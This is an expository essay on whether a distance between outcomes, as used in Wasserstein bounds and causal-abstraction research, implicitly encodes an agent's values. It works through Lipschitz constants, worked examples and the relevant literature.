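# Whether a ground metric on outcomes already encodes what an agent values

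## What is a ground metric on outcomes, and what is it used for?

A ground metric is a measure of the distance between any two individual outcomes, or possible states of the world. It is called "ground" because mathematicians use it as the base for defining distances between probability distributions. Researchers in machine learning and causal modelling use those distances to measure how wrong a forecast is, or how much a simplified model loses.

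Two photographs of a hospital ward can match in nearly every pixel even though the patient is alive in one and dead in the other. A program that compares them pixel by pixel will correctly calculate a tiny distance between them, but the patient's family would struggle to name two scenes further apart. This raises the question of whether anyone can choose a distance between outcomes without deciding, perhaps without noticing, which differences matter.

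### The basic terms

An *outcome* is a possible state or history of the world, as some model describes it. In a simple model of a heated room, the outcome might be just the temperature at noon. A *utility* is a function that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for an agent. Someone who wants the room at 20 degrees, and minds every degree of deviation equally, might have the utility $U(t) = -3|t-20|$.

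A *metric* $d$ assigns a distance to each pair of outcomes and obeys three rules. The distance is zero exactly when the two outcomes are the same, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third outcome is never shorter than going directly. The difference in degrees between two temperatures is a metric. A *pseudometric* relaxes the first rule, so two different outcomes can be at distance zero. If the model of the room also records humidity, but $d$ still compares only temperatures, then a dry room and a damp room, both at 20 degrees, are at distance zero.

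A utility $U$ also defines a distance between outcomes $x$ and $y$, the *utility-induced distance* $|U(x)-U(y)|$. For the person above, 18 degrees and 22 degrees are equally bad, so this distance between them is zero, even though the temperatures differ by four degrees.

The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of a utility $U$ is the most that $U$ can change per unit of distance. Formally, it is the smallest $L$ with $|U(x)-U(y)| \le L\,d(x,y)$ for all outcomes $x$ and $y$. In the example, $L$ is 3 per degree.

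That leaves distances between distributions. Suppose one forecast puts the room at 20 degrees for certain and another gives even odds of 20 and 24. To turn the first forecast into the second, half of the probability has to travel four degrees, an average of two. This least average journey is the *Wasserstein distance*. A *transport plan* $\pi$ lists how much probability $\pi(x,y)$ goes from each outcome $x$ to each outcome $y$, and the distance from $P$ to $Q$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

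$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, trace this formulation to a 1942 paper by Leonid Kantorovich. Gaspard Monge's 1781 version sent everything at one outcome to a single destination, so it could not have split the certain forecast of 20 degrees in two. A common variant, the 2-Wasserstein distance, averages the squared distances and takes the square root of the result. It is never smaller than the version without squaring.

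### The bound on expected utility

The metric owes much of its importance to one inequality. If a utility has Lipschitz constant $L$ under $d$, then for any two distributions

$$|E_P[U]-E_Q[U]| \le L\cdot W(P,Q).$$

The proof takes a few lines. Assume finitely many outcomes, and let $\pi$ be the cheapest transport plan. Summing $\pi(x,y)$ over $y$ gives $P(x)$, and summing over $x$ gives $Q(y)$, so the gap in expected utility is a sum over journeys:

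$$E_P[U]-E_Q[U]=\sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\,\bigl(U(x)-U(y)\bigr).$$

Each bracket is at most $L\,d(x,y)$, so the whole sum is at most $L$ times the average distance the plan moves probability, which is $L\cdot W(P,Q)$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same bound for the difference with the opposite sign. The bound is exact in the heated room, where the certain forecast has expected utility 0 and the even-odds forecast has −6. The difference is 6, which equals $L\cdot W(P,Q)=3\times 2$.

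A planner can use this without knowing much about the utility. Suppose an agent chooses among actions with a faulty model, and for every action the model's forecast is within Wasserstein distance $w$ of the true distribution. The agent may overrate the action it picks by up to $Lw$ and underrate the best one by up to $Lw$, so it loses at most $2Lw$ by relying on the model.

Kantorovich and Gennadii Rubinstein proved a dual formula, in which the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ equals the largest difference in expected value between them for any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The bound therefore cannot be improved if $L$ is all we know about the utility. A small Wasserstein distance guarantees similar expected values for utilities that change slowly with respect to $d$, and changing $d$ changes which utilities those are. If $d$ is a pseudometric that puts two different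 outcomes at distance zero, a utility that assigns them different values has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound does not apply to it.

### Replacing a detailed causal model with a coarse one

Researchers who study causal abstraction make this choice in practice. A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, so a user can set a variable by hand and compute the effect on the others. Scientists often want to replace a detailed model with a coarser one, and then they need to know how much error this introduces.

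*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses El Niño as an example. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific. The coarse model has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature pattern, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. To predict the coarse result of changing the wind, one can either run the detailed model and coarsen its answer, or coarsen the change and run the coarse model. The two answers agree if the abstraction is exact. Otherwise, the abstraction's error is the largest distance between them under any intervention. When background conditions are uncertain, Beckers et al. average the distance over those conditions before finding the largest.

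That distance has to come from somewhere. Beckers and colleagues assume that every model comes with a metric on its states, which they describe as typically straightforward to define, by comparing the values of each variable. In the next paragraph they call the choice "application-dependent" and give an example with five variables. To get the distance between two states, one squares the difference in each variable, multiplies it by a weight for that variable, adds up the five results and takes the square root. The weights stand for how important each variable is to the researcher. A researcher with no interest in gender gives it weight zero. Another cares about gender but not about height, and sets the weights accordingly. The authors then leave the distance unspecified, having said that it makes a crucial difference to how good an abstraction looks. (A zero weight also breaks their own first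 rule for a metric, since two people who differ only in gender end up at distance zero. Strictly, the example is a pseudometric.)

The choice of metric also affects how errors change when a detailed model is coarsened. The detailed model has its own metric, which Beckers and colleagues point out may be unrelated to the coarse model's. An error of size $\alpha$ in the detailed model can become an error of $k\alpha$ after coarsening, where $k$, the Lipschitz constant of the coarsening map, is the largest ratio of coarse distance to detailed distance among the states compared. If the detailed level is the ward photographs and the coarse level is "alive or dead", $k$ would be very large.

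Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, grant that an adjustable metric lets its user capture the aspects of a model that are of interest, but they object to it on two grounds. First, a metric on coarse variables requires the modeller to rate the importance of newly invented variables before knowing whether they are useful. Second, choosing any metric takes detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and someone with that knowledge could instead test directly whether the coarse model leads to good actions.

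Their substitute is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which needs no metric on outcomes. If a fair coin decides which of two models generates an outcome, the distance is the square root of the information that the outcome gives an observer about the coin. When modellers simplify in stages, the total error is also never more than the sum of the errors at each stage. In an example with two air conditioners and a thermometer, dropping the influence of one machine and then the other gives errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives 0.22 and 0.39 for the steps but 1.52 for the whole. Wasserstein distances guarantee the bound only if no map between levels stretches distances. Rischel and Weichwald show the failure with two points that lie 1 apart at one level and 2 apart at the next, which amounts to a change of units. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal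 Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also uses a Jensen-Shannon error, taking the worst case over interventions.

The argument from intended use against choosing a metric is incomplete, because a modeller may know roughly what kind of difference will matter without knowing the exact task.

 

A Lipschitz bound covers the middle case that the dilemma leaves out. It applies to every utility that varies slowly under $d$, so it doesn't require knowing which of them the user has. A small Jensen-Shannon distance covers more utilities, because it ensures that the expected value of any utility confined to a fixed range barely changes. But the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores how close different outcomes are. If one model predicts 20 degrees for certain and the other 21, their distance is 1, the maximum, and it would still be 1 if the other predicted 90.

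### Where later work gets its distance

Felekis and colleagues (2023) wanted to learn the coarsening map from data by optimal transport. States of the detailed and coarse models have different variables, so the usual distances between lists of numbers give no meaningful cost for moving one to the other. Felekis and colleagues therefore built a cost from experiments. It starts at the number of interventions the two models share and drops by one for each intervention with which both states agree.

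In a small model of smoking, tar and cancer, this metric had an average error of 0.010, against 0.087 for the Hamming distance, which counts mismatched values. With only two interventions, the Hamming distance did slightly better (0.229 against 0.249), and on data from battery manufacturing it did much better (0.220 against 0.379). The metric's detail is therefore limited by the experiments used to build it, and someone chose those experiments with what people can change or want to understand in mind.

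Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, take the most direct approach and measure distance in reward. Their learner must choose which community to lock down in a simulated epidemic, and can first try out options in a coarse simulator that takes little compute. The reward is minus the total number of infections. They compute 2-Wasserstein distances between distributions of this reward, so the ground metric is a difference in utility and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The coarse counterpart of the truly best choice can fall below the best coarse choice by at most twice the sum of two such distances, so the learner can discard any option that falls further below. The metric ignores everything except reward, which makes the guarantee tight but puts two epidemics with equal infection totals at distance zero, regardless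 of who fell ill.

In other work, the distance is chosen to reflect a guess about what may go wrong. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, look for a coarsening map that works under every disturbance within a 2-Wasserstein ball around the observed data. In their test on coloured images of digits, they place the ball in pixel space only, because they treat the disturbances there as sensory, so the distance describes noise in the images. Under full corruption, the error was about 22,200 for a method without this protection, 215 with the radius their theory recommends, and 48 with the best radius they tried.

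*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating belief from interest. Its motivating case is a respiratory therapy that doctors tested in a city and want to use in a rural region. The modeller limits the possible shift between the two places in one of four ways, either with a cap on its total size or with separate caps for each equation, each cause or each coefficient. The authors advise choosing based on what is already known about the shift. In a separate step, the modeller lists which variables are of interest after an intervention, but the error over these variables is Euclidean and unweighted. If the list held both days in hospital and degrees of fever, the units of the data would determine how many degrees counted as much as one day.

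### Measuring device or statement of what matters

Some authors treat the metric as a tool. *Look Back* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with learned models of the world, measures errors in predicted next states by the Wasserstein distance rather than the Hellinger distance, because the latter compares probabilities without accounting for "physical distances". A prediction that puts a robot one centimetre off should count as better than one that puts it a metre off, and that judgment does not seem to involve ethics.

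Other papers take account of what is at stake from the start. Beckers and colleagues use weights that represent degrees of importance to a researcher, and Dyer and colleagues use the reward itself as their epidemic metric. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the value that an agent loses by lumping states together. In that paper, a lumping is exact only if the merged states have the same rewards and the same prospects. Rischel and Weichwald also think that a metric on outcomes reflects how important those outcomes are, so they prefer not to use one.

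Defenders of the neutral reading can reasonably reply that the utility appears in only one of the bound's two factors. On their reading, $d$ measures how far apart outcomes are and $L$ measures how much the agent minds, so an agent with different values can keep $d$ and change $L$. But a bound with a huge $L$ excludes almost nothing. If the utility depends on whether the patient lives, pixel distance needs an $L$ so large that, for all but the most accurate forecasts, the bound on lost value exceeds any possible loss. A user who wants an informative bound will look for a metric that puts life and death far apart, which means using the utility to choose the metric.

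## How can the same utility vary gently under one metric and abruptly under another?

Suppose the hospital ward has only four possible outcomes, because the lamp is either on or off and the patient is either alive or dead. The pixel distance between photographs of two outcomes is 0.9 if the lamp differs, because the light changes nearly every pixel, plus 0.01 if the patient differs. The agent cares only about the patient, so utility is 1 if the patient lives and 0 otherwise.

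If two outcomes differ only in the lamp, the change in utility per unit of distance is 0/0.9, which is zero. If they differ in both the lamp and the patient, it is 1/0.91, about 1.1. If they differ only in the patient, it is 1/0.01, or 100. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these ratios, so it is 100.

Suppose the true outcome is "alive, lamp on". Forecast A has the lamp on but gives the patient a 50% chance of death. Half of its probability is 0.01 away from the true outcome, so its Wasserstein distance from the truth is 0.005, but its expected utility is off by 0.5. Forecast B has the patient alive for certain but the lamp off. Its distance from the truth is 0.9, but its expected utility is exactly right. B is 180 times worse than A by pixel distance, but anyone who cares about the patient would find B much the better forecast.

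The weights cause this problem, so we can change them to 0.01 for the lamp and 1 for the patient and call the new metric the bedside distance. The patient utility now has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the two errors are in the right order. But a different agent, perhaps an electrician, cares only whether the lamp is on. The table gives all four combinations of metric and utility. "Bound" is the Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance, and "actual" is the true error in expected utility.

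| Agent cares about | Metric | Lipschitz constant | A: distance | A: bound | A: actual | B: distance | B: bound | B: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Pixel | 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90 | 0 |
| Patient | Bedside | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Lamp | Pixel | 1.11 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | Bedside | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

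The bound holds in all eight cases, but for the electrician, the pixel distance is an excellent metric and the bedside distance is useless.

The patient utility's Lipschitz constant of 100 under the pixel distance depends on the units of distance, so it doesn't measure steepness by itself. Multiplying every pixel distance by 100 lowers the constant to 1, but the Wasserstein distances grow by the same factor, so the bounds stay at 0.5 and 90. To get a measure that doesn't depend on units, we can multiply the Lipschitz constant by the largest distance between any two outcomes and divide by the full range of the utility. The result is never less than 1. For the patient utility, it is 91 under the pixel distance and 1.01 under the bedside distance. For the electrician's utility, it is 1.01 under the pixel distance and 101 under the bedside distance.

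*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar mismatch for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. In one of its constructions, the next state has two coordinates, only one of which affects the reward, and the model always gets the other one wrong. The model's error is therefore as large as possible in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. But the model still assigns the correct value to every plan, as forecast B does.

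In their other construction, one action succeeds with probability 1/2 and another with probability $1/2-\epsilon/2$, but the model gives the second a probability of $1/2+\epsilon/2$. The agent picks the worse action however small $\epsilon$ is. This is milder than forecast A, because the agent loses only $\epsilon/2$ of the reward, and the loss shrinks along with the error. With forecast A, a distance of 0.005 leads to the loss of half of everything at stake. Under total variation, all pairs of different outcomes are equally far apart, so a 50% chance of death would count as a distance of 0.5. That distance becomes 0.005 only under a ground metric with a small weight on the patient.

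### Infinitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, such as the four here, every utility is Lipschitz under every metric. There are only finitely many pairs of different outcomes, and each pair is a positive distance apart, so the ratios of utility difference to distance have a maximum. Changing the metric can therefore change only the size of the Lipschitz constant. With infinitely many outcomes, the ratios may grow without limit, and then the utility has no Lipschitz constant.

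When outcomes are positive amounts of wealth, the money distance between two amounts $w$ and $v$ is their difference in dollars. The log distance is $|\ln w-\ln v|$, which depends only on their ratio, so going from one dollar to two is as far as going from one million to two million (0.69 in both cases). If an agent's utility is $\ln w$, every doubling of wealth is equally good for it, and its utility has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the log distance.

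Under the money distance, the utility $\ln w$ has no Lipschitz constant. *Another introduction to the geometry of metric spaces* (2007) states that a differentiable function on the line is Lipschitz with constant $C$ exactly when its slope never exceeds $C$ in size. The slope of $\ln w$ is $1/w$, which grows without bound as $w$ approaches zero. The agent loses 0.69 units of utility when its wealth falls from 100,000 dollars to 50,000, and the same amount when it falls from two cents to one.

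Plain wealth, $U(w)=w$, shows the reverse pattern. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 under the money distance, but it has no finite constant under the log distance, because the same log distance covers more dollars as wealth grows. Suppose someone with one dollar could get either a 1-in-1,000 chance of having a million dollars instead or about 1.4 cents more for certain. Under the log distance, both improvements are at a Wasserstein distance of 0.0138 from the starting point. This matches the values of an agent with logarithmic utility, for whom the two are worth the same. For an agent with plain utility, however, the first is worth about 1,000 dollars and the second 1.4 cents.

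Both failures come from extreme values of wealth. If wealth always stays between 1,000 and 1,000,000 dollars, both utilities are Lipschitz under both metrics. Log wealth has a constant of 0.001 per dollar, and plain wealth has a constant of 1,000,000 per unit of log distance. These constants can't be compared directly because their units differ, but the unit-free measure is about 145 for log wealth under the money distance and about 7 for plain wealth under the log distance. So a modeller who rules out destitution can get a bound for log wealth from the money distance, but the bound is loose.

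Modellers can also choose a metric to fit a utility. The utility $\sqrt{w}$ is infinitely steep at zero under the money distance, but the square root of that distance is also a metric, and under it $\sqrt{w}$ has Lipschitz constant 1. *Notes on metrics, measures, and dimensions* calls such a metric a "snowflake" and shows that raising a distance to any power between 0 and 1 gives a metric. Squaring the distance doesn't work, because the result isn't a metric and the only functions on the line that are Lipschitz under it are constants, which rate all outcomes the same.

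### When two metrics admit the same utilities

Two metrics $d_1$ and $d_2$ on the same outcomes are *Lipschitz equivalent* if there are constants $a$ and $b$ such that $d_1\le a\,d_2$ and $d_2\le b\,d_1$ for every pair of outcomes. Lipschitz equivalent metrics have the same Lipschitz utilities. If $U$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ under $d_1$, then the utilities of any two outcomes differ by at most $L\,d_1\le aL\,d_2$, so the constant of $U$ under $d_2$ is at most $aL$. The same argument works in the other direction, with $b$ in place of $a$.

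On the ward, the pixel distance is never more than 90 times the bedside distance, and the bedside distance is never more than 100 times the pixel distance. In the table, switching from pixel to bedside distance raises the electrician's constant by the full factor of 90, from 1.11 to 100, and switching back raises the patient utility's constant by the full factor of 100, from 1 to 100. No such limits exist for wealth, because a one-dollar difference is a huge log distance near zero and a tiny one among billionaires.

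Conversely, metrics that admit the same Lipschitz utilities must be equivalent. Fix an outcome $p$ and consider the function that gives each outcome its $d_1$-distance from $p$. By the triangle inequality, it has Lipschitz constant 1 under $d_1$. If it is also Lipschitz under $d_2$, with constant $c_p$, then $d_1(p,x)\le c_p\,d_2(p,x)$ for every $x$. But $c_p$ might grow without limit as $p$ changes. A theorem of Garrido and Jaramillo, stated in *Real-valued Lipschitz functions and metric properties of functions* (Beer and Garrido, 2020), rules this out. By this theorem, a map between metric spaces is Lipschitz if and only if following it with any real-valued Lipschitz function always gives a Lipschitz function. Applying it to the identity map from the outcomes under $d_2$ to the same outcomes under $d_1$ gives a single constant that works for all $p$.

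Equivalence in this sense is a much stronger condition than having the same convergent sequences of outcomes. The money and log distances already have the same convergent sequences for positive wealth. *Lipschitz-free spaces over Cantor sets and approximation properties* (Talimdjioski, 2023) gives a more extreme case on the set of all infinite strings of zeros and ones. It describes a family of metrics, as many as there are real numbers, that all have the same convergent sequences, but no two of them are Lipschitz equivalent, even after relabelling the strings. This is because they give the set different fractal dimensions, and a relabelling that stretches or shrinks distances by at most a fixed factor cannot change the dimension. (Talimdjioski cites Nik Weaver's book *Lipschitz Algebras* for the general theory.) So two modellers could agree about which outcomes get arbitrarily close to which,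 and still disagree about which utilities have a bound on how fast they change with distance.

This needs qualifying for bounded utilities, whose values all lie in a fixed range. Suppose a modeller caps the money distance at one million dollars, so that any two fortunes further apart than that count as a million apart. The capped and uncapped metrics are not equivalent, because a utility equal to wealth is Lipschitz only under the uncapped one. But the same bounded utilities are Lipschitz under both, because a utility with range $R$ can change by at most $R$ over any distance. *A Banach-Stone Theorem for Lipschitz Functions* (Garrido, 2001) makes the general point that the bounded Lipschitz functions alone do not usually determine a space's Lipschitz structure. Whether a bounded utility is Lipschitz therefore depends on how the metric treats nearby outcomes, and hardly at all on how it treats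 remote ones.

### Thresholds

A utility with a threshold can change abruptly between nearby outcomes. Suppose the pipes in the heated room burst if the temperature falls below 0 degrees, and utility is 1 if they survive and 0 if they burst. Rooms at 0.001 and −0.001 degrees are 0.002 degrees apart but differ in utility by 1, so the ratio of utility difference to distance is 500. Closer pairs on either side of 0 give higher ratios, without limit. Zhu and colleagues derive a version of the Wasserstein bound and call its Lipschitz assumption "indispensable" because a small error in the metric on states does not limit the error in a value that jumps.

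The metric can still be useful if the true temperature is far from the threshold. Suppose the room is really at 20 degrees and the forecast is within a Wasserstein distance of 1 degree. Any probability the forecast puts below zero is at least 20 degrees from the truth, so at most 1/20 of the probability can be there, and the forecast misjudges expected utility by at most 0.05. In general, the error is at most $W/m$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $m$ is the distance from the true outcome to the nearest bad one. If the room is really at half a degree, this bound is 2, which is no help because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

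Some thresholds leave no room for a margin anywhere. A public log file of a million characters might be harmless unless it contains a certain 12-character password. If the distance between two files is the share of characters that differ, every harmless file is within 0.000012 of a disastrous one, because pasting the password over existing text changes at most 12 characters. A forecast of the file that gets 1% of the characters wrong then has a bound of at least 833 on a utility that runs from 0 to 1. The bound excludes nothing unless the forecast averages fewer than 12 wrong characters in the million. Total variation is no better here, because it treats files that differ by one character as entirely different.

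The same is true of the ward. Every photograph of a living patient is within 0.01 of one of a dead patient, and that distance depends on the camera's position. If the camera moves back until the patient fills a hundredth as much of the frame, the constant rises from 100 to 10,000, though nothing about the patient or the agent's values has changed.

If the night's temperature is uncertain, the probability of burst pipes changes gradually as someone turns the thermostat. Averaging over uncertainty in this way makes the agent's prospects smooth in today's state, but the bound requires value to be smooth in tomorrow's. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states its Wasserstein guarantee on the condition that the *average* value of the next state is Lipschitz in the current state, but the proof uses the Lipschitz constant of the value itself.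 Suppose a simulator predicts 0.001 degrees for tomorrow whatever happens today. The average is then constant, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. If the true temperature is −0.001, the simulator is off by only 0.002 degrees, yet the pipes burst. The paper adds that values are Lipschitz when the dynamics and the rewards both are, but a reward with a threshold is not Lipschitz.

### Accepting a large constant

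On any finite set, utility has a Lipschitz constant under the pixel distance, so a defender of that distance can choose a large constant, such as 100 or 10,000, and the bound still holds. A large constant does no harm when utility changes at the same rate everywhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that its bound on value error is tight when the dynamics are deterministic and linear and the reward is linear.

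In the ward, by contrast, utility is steep in one direction and flat in the other, but the constant for the steep direction applies to both. Since utility runs from 0 to 1, the bound rules anything out only if the Wasserstein distance is below 0.01. The lamp alone contributes 0.9 times the chance that the forecast is wrong about it. The bound can therefore give some assurance about the patient only if the forecast has at least a 98.9% chance of being right about the lamp. A planner who uses the model to pick actions may lose up to twice the constant times the distance, so the distance must be below 0.005, which raises the required chance to at least 99.4%.

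Planning ahead makes this worse, because the Lipschitz constant that matters is then the value function's, and the value function adds up consequences over many steps. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives the formula $K_c/(1-\beta K_T)$ for this constant, where $K_c$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost at each step, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $K_T$ is the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can stretch distances. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no stretching, the result is ten times $K_c$. If each step stretches distances by 10%, it is a hundred times $K_c$, and at a little over 11% the formula no longer gives a finite answer. The choice of metric affects both $K_c$ and $K_T$.

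A more refined reply is to let the constant vary across the space. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) uses a local Lipschitz constant for the value function. Its bound has one term with the local constant and another with the largest possible value, and the weight on the second term falls as the model learns from more data. This should help with the pipes, where most temperatures are far from freezing. It does little for the ward under the pixel distance. A neighbourhood of radius 0.01 around the outcome where the patient lives includes the one where the patient dies, and any smaller neighbourhood includes no other outcome, so the local constant is either 100 or trivially zero.

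None of these replies changes the ordering of the errors. Multiplying every distance by 100, for example, turns 0.005 and 0.9 into 0.5 and 90, so forecast A still has a smaller error than forecast B. A modeller who chooses between them by distance from the truth will choose A, whatever the constant.

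## How much of an agent's values does a metric fix?

The claim that a metric "encodes" an agent's values could mean any of four things.

- *The metric determines which outcomes the agent prefers.* No metric does this, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.
- *The metric limits how much can be at stake between two outcomes.* It does so only together with a stated Lipschitz constant, or with a tolerance for error that implies one.
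- *The metric ranks errors by seriousness.* It does this on its own, as soon as someone uses it to score forecasts.
- *Someone chose the metric because of their values.* This is a fact about the metric's history, and the distances alone cannot settle it.

### From metrics to utilities and back

Every metric $d$ determines a set of utilities, which we call the *class* of $d$. A utility is in this class if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, meaning that its values at any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between them.

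In the other direction, every set $\mathcal{U}$ of utilities gives a distance, the largest difference that any of them makes between two outcomes:

$$d_{\mathcal{U}}(x,y)=\max_{U\in\mathcal{U}}|U(x)-U(y)|.$$

If the set of utilities is infinite, there may be no largest difference, and the distance is then the smallest number that no difference exceeds. If the set contains only one utility $U$, the distance is the utility-induced distance $|U(x)-U(y)|$. Each difference is a pseudometric, and *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics* (2017) proves that the largest of several pseudometrics is also a pseudometric.

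*Hennessy-Milner Theorems via Galois Connections* (Beohar, Gurke and colleagues, 2022) studies how these two operations are related, using the behaviour of computing systems. A logical formula assigns each state of a system a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference between their degrees of truth under any formula. The mathematics doesn't depend on these functions being formulas, so we can use utilities instead.

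All the utilities in $\mathcal{U}$ belong to the class of $d$ exactly when $d_{\mathcal{U}}\le d$ for every pair of outcomes, because both conditions require that $|U(x)-U(y)|\le d(x,y)$ for every $U$ in $\mathcal{U}$ and every $x$ and $y$. A modeller who wants a metric to cover a list of known utilities can therefore check that, for every pair, the metric is at least as large as the largest difference in value under any of those utilities. The induced distance $d_{\mathcal{U}}$ is the smallest distance that meets this condition.

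The other result is that going from a metric to its class and back returns the same metric. No utility in the class differs by more than $d(x,y)$ between $x$ and $y$, so the distance we get back is at most $d(x,y)$. The utility $V(z)=d(x,z)$, which rates each outcome by its distance from $x$, shows that it is also at least $d(x,y)$. $V$ is in the class by the triangle inequality, and it differs by exactly $d(x,y)$ between $x$ and $y$.

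A metric and its class therefore contain the same information, so choosing a metric amounts to choosing a set of utilities. But the person who chose it may not have had those utilities in mind. An accountant who subtracts one bank balance from another gets the money distance, and so does a gambler who values each extra dollar equally and compares fortunes by their utility. We can always find utilities that would have produced a metric, because every metric is the induced distance of its own class. To learn whether values guided the choice, we would have to ask the person who made it or read their reasons, as with the importance weights that Beckers and colleagues describe.

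### What the class adds

Converting a set of utilities to a metric and back usually produces a larger set. Beohar and colleagues prove that the resulting set contains every combination of the original utilities whose value never changes between two outcomes by more than the largest change among the utilities it combines.

Replacing a utility $U$ with $-U$ leaves $|U(x)-U(y)|$ unchanged, so two agents with exactly opposite preferences belong to the same classes and have the same Lipschitz constants. No metric can therefore determine which of two outcomes is better.

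The class also contains maxima, minima and weighted averages. Suppose a couple is choosing among four holidays, at the sea or in the mountains, by train or by plane. One partner's utility is 1 for the sea and 0 for the mountains. The other's is 1 for the train and 0 for the plane. Any two different holidays differ by 1 for at least one partner, so the induced distance between them is always 1. The class therefore contains every utility whose highest and lowest values differ by at most 1.

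Some of these utilities are reasonable, such as the average of the two partners'. But the class also contains a utility that is 1 for the sea by plane and for the mountains by train, and 0 for the other two holidays. If $s$ and $t$ are the partners' utilities, this one is

$$\min\bigl(\max(s,t),\;1-\min(s,t)\bigr).$$

Neither partner holds it, and nor would any compromise between them.

The extra utilities affect how we judge forecasts. Suppose one forecast gives even odds of the sea by train and the mountains by plane, while another gives even odds of the sea by plane and the mountains by train. Each partner has an expected utility of 0.5 under both forecasts, so neither has a reason to care which is right. But the forecasts share no holiday, and any two different holidays are at distance 1, so the Wasserstein distance between the forecasts is 1, the largest possible. It is this large because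 the strange utility has an expected value of 0 under one forecast and 1 under the other.

The couple could avoid this by comparing forecasts using their two utilities instead of a ground metric. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) defines an *integral probability metric* as the largest difference between two distributions in the expected value of any function in a chosen set. If the set contains only the couple's two utilities, the distance between the two forecasts is zero. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025) lists the Wasserstein distance and total variation as integral probability metrics that use different sets of functions.

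Even this direct comparison covers more utilities than its user put in. Adding the negative of a utility leaves the distance unchanged. So does adding a weighted average of several utilities, because the difference in expected value for the average can't exceed the largest difference among the utilities averaged. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) reviews the theory of these distances, which Müller named "integral probability metrics" in 1997, and uses the term "maximal generator" for the largest set of functions that gives the same distance. For the couple, that set includes compromises between the partners but not the strange utility.

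Thresholds are a more extreme case. The Kolmogorov distance between two temperature forecasts is the largest gap, across all levels, between the probabilities they give to the temperature being at or below that level. According to *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019), the maximal generator of this distance is the set of functions whose rises and falls add up to at most 1. That set includes the utility that drops from 1 to 0 when the pipes freeze, which has no Lipschitz constant under the distance in degrees.

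Suppose one forecast spreads its probability evenly over a hundred temperatures, and another spreads it evenly over a hundred slightly higher ones that alternate with them. The Kolmogorov distance between the forecasts is only 0.01. But if the ground metric puts two temperatures at distance 1 whenever a threshold lies between them, then any two different temperatures are at distance 1, and the Wasserstein distance between the forecasts is also 1. For a utility scaled from 0 to 1, expected utility can differ that much between the forecasts only if the utility goes up and down about a hundred times as temperature rises.

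A modeller can keep the direction of preference by letting distance differ between the two directions. Beohar and colleagues also define a directed distance from $x$ to $y$, which is the most by which any utility in the set rates $x$ above $y$, or zero if none does. If the directed distance from burst pipes to intact pipes is zero, no utility in the class prefers the burst pipes. The directed version also excludes the strange holiday utility, which rates the sea by plane above the sea by train although neither partner does, but it keeps maxima, minima and averages. The proof of the bound on expected utility still works, but it now gives separate limits on how much a forecast overrates and underrates the truth.

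### Recovering a utility from its distance

We can learn the most about an agent's values from a metric when it is the absolute difference in that agent's utility between outcomes. Suppose we know the distances $d(x,y)=|U(x)-U(y)|$ but not $U$. If all the distances are zero, $U$ is constant. Otherwise, we choose two outcomes $a$ and $b$ with $d(a,b)=D>0$ and place them on a line at 0 and $D$.

Now take a third outcome $x$, at distance $r$ from $a$. It must be at either $r$ or $-r$ on the line. In the first position its distance from $b$ is $|r-D|$, and in the second it is $r+D$. These numbers differ unless $r$ is zero, so the distance from $x$ to $b$ shows which position is right. In one formula, the position is

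$$V(x)=\frac{d(a,x)^2+D^2-d(b,x)^2}{2D}.$$

The only arbitrary choices were to put $a$ at zero and $b$ to the right of $a$ instead of the left. So $V$ equals $U$ or $-U$, plus a constant.

In the heated room, where the utility is $-3|t-20|$, the distance from 20 to 21 degrees is 3, from 21 to 24 it is 9, and from 20 to 24 it is 12. The utility of 21 degrees must therefore lie between the other two. If 20 degrees has utility 0, then 21 and 24 degrees have utilities −3 and −12, or 3 and 12. The distances give the size of each difference in utility, but they don't determine whether 20 degrees is the best of the three temperatures or the worst.

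A utility-induced distance determines the unit of the recovered utility but leaves its origin and direction open. Measuring temperature, by contrast, determines neither a unit nor an origin, as Luce and Suppes point out in *Representational Measurement Theory*.

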